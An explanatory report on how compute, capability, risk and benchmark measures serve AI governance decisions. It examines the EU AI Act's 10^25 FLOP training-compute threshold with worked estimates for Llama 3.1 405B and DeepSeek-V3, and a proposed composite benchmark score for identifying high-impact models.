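# Choosing AI risk, capability and compute measures for the decisions they inform

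## What a measure can and cannot tell a decision-maker

Lawmakers, investors, forecasters and safety teams use numbers to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some laws apply only to developers who used more than a certain amount of computation to train a model. Companies check test scores before releasing a model, and economists base forecasts on revenue or on the length of tasks a model can finish. Each of these numbers is useful for some questions and misleading for others.

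Medicine has a well-documented case of such a mismatch. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats die suddenly more often than other survivors, so it seemed likely that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave patients the study drugs and monitored their heartbeat with a portable recorder. They then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo only those patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, 1,727 of the first 2,309, so by this measure the treatment had already worked in everyone they compared.

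The researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but arrhythmia killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

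The extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them did not prevent it. Blood pressure predicts heart attacks and strokes, and earlier trials had also established that lowering it reduces them. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that this is why makers of new blood-pressure drugs need only show that the drugs lower the pressure.

A *measure* is a quantity, score or category assigned to a model, chip or company by a stated procedure. A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for something harder to observe, as extra heartbeats did for the risk of sudden death in CAST. A *threshold* is the value of a measure at which a rule or decision changes. CAST, for example, enrolled patients who had six or more extra beats an hour. A *false alarm* is a case that crosses the threshold even though the thing being looked for is absent, and a *missed case* is one that doesn't cross it even though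 the thing is present.

Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose that 10 out of 200 AI models are dangerous, and that a threshold catches 30 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, which means 21 false alarms and one missed case. A higher threshold might reduce the false alarms to 5 but miss 4 dangerous models. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to the models it catches. If they only get a closer review, the lower threshold leads to 21 unnecessary reviews, but if the law bans them, the public loses 21 harmless products. A measure that is easy to apply and only selects models for closer review is called a *filter*, and many more false alarms are acceptable for a filter than for a ban.

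### From training compute to harm

Several AI rules start from *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This differs from chip speed, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 chips would take a week to reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

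Regulators care about harm, which is several steps removed from training compute. Each step also depends on factors that the previous measure doesn't capture. Training compute affects a model's *capability*, meaning what it can do when a user prompts and equips it well. Capability affects *risk*, the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk may or may not turn into actual harm.

The capability a model gains from a given amount of compute depends on its data and methods. The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error (its loss) falls in a regular way as compute grows. Lower loss tends to bring better performance, though Heim and Koessler note that performance on some tasks has worsened with scale and on others has seemed to jump. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much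 as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, while the fine-tuning involved usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total. Two models with almost the same compute can therefore differ greatly in capability.

Developers can also make a model more capable without using more training compute. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and retains much of the larger model's performance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating the capability that people use from the original training run. Developers can also use more computation when the model runs, which is called inference, for instance by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The training total does not include this computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference.

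Researchers disagree about how much this weakens compute as a proxy. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds shortsighted. Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that improvements after training would be too small to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Some newer evidence supports them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance developers reach after post-training rises consistently with compute, although the raw accuracy of models before post-training often departs from this pattern. Compute is thus a better guide to how good a model could become than to how good it is. This makes it much more useful to a regulator for deciding which models deserve attention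 than for judging a particular model. The finding also does not resolve the problem of inference.

A model's risk depends on its safeguards and who can access it, as well as its capability. A model that helps chemists find medicines may also help someone design a toxin, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the danger also depends on how many people want to do this, how competent they are, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. If one copy of a model is protected by filters and identity checks and anyone can download another, the two copies pose very different risks despite having the same capability. More capability can also lower some risks. A more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes and resists manipulation better, but Heim and Koessler found no data to settle whether this outweighs the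 greater harm from people relying on it more heavily.

Whether a risk turns into harm depends on what people do with the model and on chance, since the same attempt may succeed one day and fail the next. This makes estimates of rare harms very hard to check. For example, a year without a catastrophe barely helps distinguish a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, because such a year would occur 99.9 per cent of the time in the first case and 99 per cent of the time in the second.

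Imperfect correlations also compound when a measure is linked to risk through several steps. Heim and Koessler describe three such correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk, and conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". For example, if each correlation were 0.8, which is strong, and the errors at each step were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

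### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think present methods are not good enough for regulators to drop compute and measure risk directly, and they propose using the thresholds for different purposes.

A *compute threshold* works as a first filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, oversight and a few precautions, such as better security. It should not determine whether a developer may release a model. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler add that the companies renting out the chips can verify the figure without seeing the model's design. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter requirements that are easier to reverse. If later tests show that a model above the threshold is harmless, the developer should be able to drop the precautions.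 The United States Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a thorough assessment of the ecological risk.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy built on such thresholds, covering areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Capability tests are a closer indicator of risk than compute is, and their results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. The labels can be confusing, since OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model can do.

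A *risk threshold*, as Koessler and colleagues use the term, limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For example, the limit might be that a system must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. In principle this is the right basis for a decision. A harmless model does not exceed the limit just because it is large or capable, and a company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and to biological harm. Setting the limit before the results come in also makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

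AI risk is hard to estimate. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, but AI developers have few past accidents from which to estimate a comparable figure. Companies know what their models can do and governments know more about the attackers, so neither has all the information needed. A company that wants to release a model can also skew an uncertain estimate in its favour. Even a good estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

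Their recommendation is to use the risk threshold mainly in setting the capability threshold:

1. The company or regulator decides how much risk is tolerable.
2. Analysts trace the pathways by which a capability could lead to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
3. Testers check whether the model has reached that level.

The second step requires judging likelihood, but Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked only whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm. A threshold set that way may be too strict, since attackers may lack access or defenders may have caught up. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform the decision alongside other considerations, but not to determine it.

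### Why validity belongs to a use

The advice to use compute as a filter and not as a verdict is an instance of a principle that educational and psychological testing worked out long before AI. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give test scores and the actions they base on them, and is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". Early theorists had treated it as a fixed property of a test that could be expressed as a statistic.

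In one of his examples, a test of subject knowledge has questions that are hard to read, so poor readers' scores understate their knowledge. The same scores may still serve well when used to predict performance in work where reading ability matters too.

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the concept people say it measures. Messick named two main ways for a score to fail. It can cover too little of the concept (construct underrepresentation), or it can pick up things outside it (construct-irrelevant variance). Training compute does both as a measure of danger, because it omits safeguards and rises with computation spent on harmless skills. Researchers now also examine the construct validity of AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Messick also separated bad outcomes caused by a faulty measurement from those that follow an accurate one.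 If a rule burdens a small company because the measure misjudges its model, the measure should be fixed, but if the model really is dangerous, whether a small company should carry that burden is a policy question.

The American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies adopted the principle in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Some theorists object that this confuses what a score means with whether it is wise to act on it. Shepard (2016) defends the definition in *Evaluating test validity*, arguing that interpretation and use form one idea. Her position is the stronger one for a decision-maker, because a score that means exactly what its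 designers intended can still be the wrong basis for a particular decision.

Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned the principle into a practical method called the argument-based approach. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* brings its history of the idea up to date with this approach. The user of a score writes down every inference between the score and the decision, then looks for evidence on each. The steps from compute to harm form an argument of this kind, and a regulator needs fewer of them to hold to justify a closer look at a model than to justify a ban.

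A new use needs new evidence, even when the old evidence was excellent. CAST, for example, studied people who had recently had a heart attack, and its first report stated that nobody knew whether the findings applied to other patients. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors nevertheless applied the findings to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data.

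### Scales and targets

The type of scale limits how a number can be used. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. An *interval* scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The difference between 10 °C and 20 °C equals that between 20 °C and 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so multiples make sense, and a 10-kilogram sack weighs twice as much as a 5-kilogram one.

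A measure can lose some of these properties when it becomes a proxy. Training compute is a ratio scale for operations, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations is ten times 10<sup>25</sup>, but a model trained with ten times the compute is not ten times as capable. Similarly, a benchmark score of 80 per cent means twice as many correct answers as 40 per cent, but the scores may only show which model is more capable, not by how much. The scale also affects which statistics make sense. When several graders mark an AI agent's work from 1 to 5, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends a measure of their agreement that takes the order of the marks into account. A simple count of mismatches would treat marks of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as marks of 1 and 5.

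People also change their behaviour once a number has consequences. Goodhart's law, as stated in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Some measures are easier to game than others. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark to escape regulation and lose little real capability, whereas cutting training compute without changing the training methods makes the model worse.

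## The EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses training compute to help decide which developers have extra safety duties. The duties concern *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Article 53 requires providers of these models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*, who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against attackers. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models have systemic risk.

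The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because it could harm health, safety, security, rights or society on a large scale. Article 51 sets out the criteria for identifying models with systemic risk.

### How Article 51 classifies models

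A model has systemic risk under Article 51 of the AI Act if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This test is relative, so an unchanged model can meet it one year and fail it two years later. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. The guidelines aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act.

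Comparing a model with the most advanced ones takes testing, and the Act leaves the choice of tests to later rules. Article 51 therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Act's preamble explains the reasoning in *Recital 111*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, which calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and treats 10<sup>25</sup> as an initial figure that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2023) had paired compute with a second threshold, the number of business users.

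In practice the presumption works as follows:

1. The provider estimates the total compute before the main training run begins.
2. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup>, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the figure and how it arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps track of its compute in case the total later crosses the line.
3. The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception, for example with benchmark results or forecasts of them.
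4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Article 55 duties apply while it decides.

The provider must prove that its model is an exception, which is harder for a model far above the threshold than for one just over it. The Commission will not drop the classification because a model has good safeguards. It reasons that such a model still poses risks that someone must manage, and it counts the safeguards towards meeting the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts that the model is an exception, the systemic-risk duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

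The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's experts took up their appointments only in June 2026, so alerts were not possible for the first ten months after the duties began to apply.

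Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not have to go through the full legislative process.

### Estimating training compute

For many large language models, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed for the network to make its prediction, and about four more are needed to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters.

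Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to the Austrian regulator RTR.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, a design known as a mixture of experts. The Commission gives the formula above only for *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. Its more general rule is to count the operations the model performs in training, so the 37 billion active parameters are the right ones to use. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

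6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above the threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B took more than 11 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own technical report, the two models score almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and DeepSeek-V3 does better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (59 per cent against 51). If DeepSeek-V3 is at least as capable as Llama 3.1 405B, the compute threshold must have misclassified one of them, because it puts only Llama 3.1 405B above the line and no capability threshold could do that.

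Whether the threshold misclassified DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B depends on the date. At the end of 2024 both were close to the best models available, so the threshold appears to have missed DeepSeek-V3. By late 2026 much stronger models had overtaken both, so Llama 3.1 405B looks like a false alarm because its training compute is still above 10<sup>25</sup>. Both comparisons are about capability, and neither shows whether anyone could do serious harm with either model.

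### What counts towards the total

The formula covers the main training run, but the Act counts all computation that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment. The guidelines therefore include fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Later training by the same provider adds to the same model's total.

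The guidelines do not count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or training separate reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They also do not count the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one. A company could therefore use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a large model, then train a small one on its outputs. The small model's total could stay below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, even though much of its ability came from the large run.

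Estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations may have used as many as 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so an honest estimate can still put a model on the wrong side of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are too far from the threshold for an error of this size to change their classification.

A provider can also estimate compute from its chips, by multiplying their number, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours for V3. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that each chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. With DeepSeek's chip-hours, this gives about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is about 1.5 times the estimate from the model's design, and most of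 the gap comes from guessing the share of top speed achieved. Both methods put DeepSeek-V3 below the threshold, but an inspector with only the chip-hours could not tell whether a model closer to the threshold had crossed it.

### Thresholds for general-purpose and modified models

The Commission's guidelines also use compute for two other classifications. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission asks whether training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose 10<sup>23</sup> because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the size mentioned in the Act's preamble.

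Parameter count and training compute match only roughly. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the line at 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, while another has only 600 million but crosses it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and a model below the line can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

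The other classification concerns companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can neither find out nor estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

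This sets a very high bar. To meet it, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use more than 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. Even a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is about what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the rule will miss most modifications that make a model more dangerous, such as those that remove its safeguards. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking. It also argues that the original provider can foresee and manage the effects of smaller changes, which is more plausible for a model kept on a company's own servers than for one that anybody can download.

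### The arguments for compute

Heim and Koessler's arguments for compute mainly support using it as a filter. The advantages they list are real, but most of them are weak reasons for using compute to determine how risky a model is.

The greatest advantage of training compute is that a provider knows it in advance, and the EU's notification rule works only because of this. By the time there is a model to test, thieves can already steal it. For deciding who should prepare for evaluations and tighten security, a rough early measure is better than an accurate one that arrives too late. Once the model exists, a regulator can look at test results and has little reason to rely on the compute figure to judge risk.

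Compute also takes little work to estimate. This matters for a filter because many developers have to check whether the rules apply to them, including small ones with no evaluation team. The Commission gives the same reason for its 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. This advantage matters little for a final judgement on a model, because the evaluations and security measures take far more work than estimating compute.

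Compute is harder for outsiders to verify in practice than in principle. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but as the DeepSeek example shows, those records leave wide uncertainty about how much compute went into a model. The EU also relies largely on what providers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute. Verification makes it harder for a developer to evade the threshold, but even an accurate compute figure can be a poor guide to a model's risk.

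Training runs that use more compute generally cost more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. On the Commission's assumptions about chip speed and use, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That would cost about 11 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own run. A company that can afford such a run can probably also afford to test the resulting model. This argument concerns who should bear the burden of regulation and does not show that cheap models are safe. It also weakens as computation gets cheaper and smaller companies reach the threshold.

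### The arguments against compute

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The lab made similar points in a policy paper. Hooker argues that the link between compute and capability is unstable because of better data, better methods and improvements made after training. She prefers thresholds that change as the field does and that combine compute with other measures.

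One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023 that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. The formula therefore gives 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Llama, a ratio of about 5. This is still a serious problem for ranking models by compute. It matters less for a filter, which fails only when it misclassifies a model, because both models are below 10<sup>25</sup>.

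*Algorithmic efficiency* is the amount of capability a developer gets from each operation, and its growth weakens a fixed threshold more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, the compute needed halved three times between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. What once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would then take about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The estimate is uncertain, and its range of 5 to 14 months per halving implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 3 and 28. Even a threefold fall is enough for the threshold to start missing models that it was meant to catch.

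Training after the main run is less of a problem because the EU's total includes it, but a small amount of it can add a lot of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5, and put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Judging the two models by compute alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. A threshold can still work as an initial filter as long as the leading developers' main runs are far above it.

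The EU's total includes the compute used to train a model to reason for longer, but not the compute used when people run the model. A model can therefore become much more capable when a user pays for long reasoning or runs many copies at once, with no change in its training compute. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because training compute does not measure that gain in capability. A regulator would have to test the model with as much compute as a determined user could afford.

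Hooker's arguments against treating the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold as a measure of danger are convincing. If the threshold is used as a filter, her arguments show that it needs regular adjustment and a second way to catch the models it misses. The EU's threshold is closest to a filter, since much of what it triggers is evaluation. But the duties start at once, the provider has to prove that its model is an exception, and safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption. False alarms therefore burden providers more than they would if the threshold only led to an initial review. To catch the models that the threshold misses, the Commission has to designate them, and their providers have no duty to notify it.

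### How many models cross the threshold

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. Many of the compute figures are estimates, because several leading companies do not publish them.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90 per cent confidence that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the threshold by the end of 2028. They also forecast that the number of new models above the threshold will rise every year. They projected the total compute that developers will use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes using the pattern of past years, and counted the models above the threshold. The result depends on investment continuing to grow and on developers dividing their compute between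 large and small models much as they did before.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and covers only models within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast for this threshold was 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth. A moving threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities much better, because 200 models cannot all be among the most advanced. As the number of models above the fixed threshold rises, more providers will have good grounds to argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission will have to examine each argument.

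But a large count does not prove that the threshold is too low. A model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack in 2024 can still do so in 2028, even if many better models exist by then, unless defences have improved. A regulator concerned with what a model can do has reason to lower the threshold as algorithms become more efficient, since dangerous capabilities then take less compute, while one concerned with the most advanced models has reason to raise it as training runs grow. The Act's preamble lists both algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, but does not specify the direction. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it, though the purpose of preventing large-scale harm gives at least some reason for caution.

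### The calls to update the threshold

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that the French government had asked the Commission in January 2025 to update it before the duties took effect that August. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by July Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

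The duties took effect in August 2025 with the compute threshold unchanged. An internal note on the Commission's priorities for 2026 included the review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Designation is the only way the Commission can classify a model like DeepSeek-V3 as having systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to exceed it, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

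The threshold is still 10<sup>25</sup> in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's published text of the Act as of 27 July 2026. That version includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, which postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this threshold. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

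The guidelines also appear unchanged. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives only one publication date, 18 July 2025. Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News* dates them to 18 July 2026, but the matching day and month suggest that the year is a misprint. When the scientific panel met in November 2026, the Commission's account of its work covered model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but did not mention a new compute figure.

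## Benchmark scores and user numbers as alternatives to compute in the EU

Training compute cannot settle every classification under the AI Act. The Commission must also judge providers' claims that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is an exception, and decide which models below the threshold to designate. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on classifying general-purpose models. The proposals don't commit the Commission to anything. Three of the studies concern measures other than compute, and each answers a different question:

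- **Is the model among the most advanced?** Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine benchmark scores into a single measure of capability.
- **Does it behave dangerously?** Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding tests for specific harms.
- **Do so many people use it that even small faults matter?** Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose counting users.

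The same model can rank high on user numbers and low on benchmark scores, or the reverse. An old chatbot can have 50 million users without being advanced, while a model that few people use may be able to help someone plan a cyberattack.

### Combining benchmarks into a capability score

The Act's test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues would make this comparison with a basket of benchmarks that are widely accepted, publicly available and cheap to run. They suggest six:

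- MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on many academic subjects with ten answer options each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks
- parts of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, which test whether a model can carry out software and machine-learning work as an agent, using tools over many steps.

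To turn the scores into one number, they use *principal component analysis*. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the scores overlap a good deal. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Like Epoch AI's composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the result is meant to capture general capability. The procedure has four steps:

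1. The regulator collects the scores of many models, from weak to strong, on every benchmark.
2. It rescales each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate.
3. It runs the analysis to find the weight of each benchmark.
4. It chooses a reference model that it considers borderline. That model's score becomes the threshold.

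Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. The main component accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between models. The rest includes differences in profile, such as being good at programming but poor at science, which a single number loses. They obtained this formula:

Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G its result on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. All four are fractions, so 73.5 per cent is 0.735. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores varied least on it, which makes each percentage point count for more. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the sample a score of zero, so the zero point is arbitrary.

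For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, the formula gives:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights the result is 0.99, and this is the threshold. The table shows some of the scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues reported.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
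| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (threshold) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |

DeepSeek-V3 is above this threshold and Llama 3.1 405B is below it. The compute threshold classifies them the other way round. The benchmark classification is more believable as a guide to which models are the most advanced.

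The choice of reference model affects the outcome far more than the benchmark weights do. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary, suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025, and leave the decision to the regulator. A plain average of the four benchmarks puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend equal weights if the regulator wants a simple method.

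They also checked how stable the ranking was by adding random noise to the scores and by leaving out benchmarks or models. The order mostly changed little. But a stable ranking can still misclassify models close to the threshold. Mistral Large fell 0.05 short of the threshold and would have passed it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

### Testing in three tiers

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three tiers of testing:

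1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65 per cent needs no further tests.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 per cent.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and calculates the combined score.

The percentages are illustrative, but they work well on the 33 models. MMLU-Pro alone would exempt 19 of them, and all nine models at or above the GPT-4o threshold would reach the third tier.

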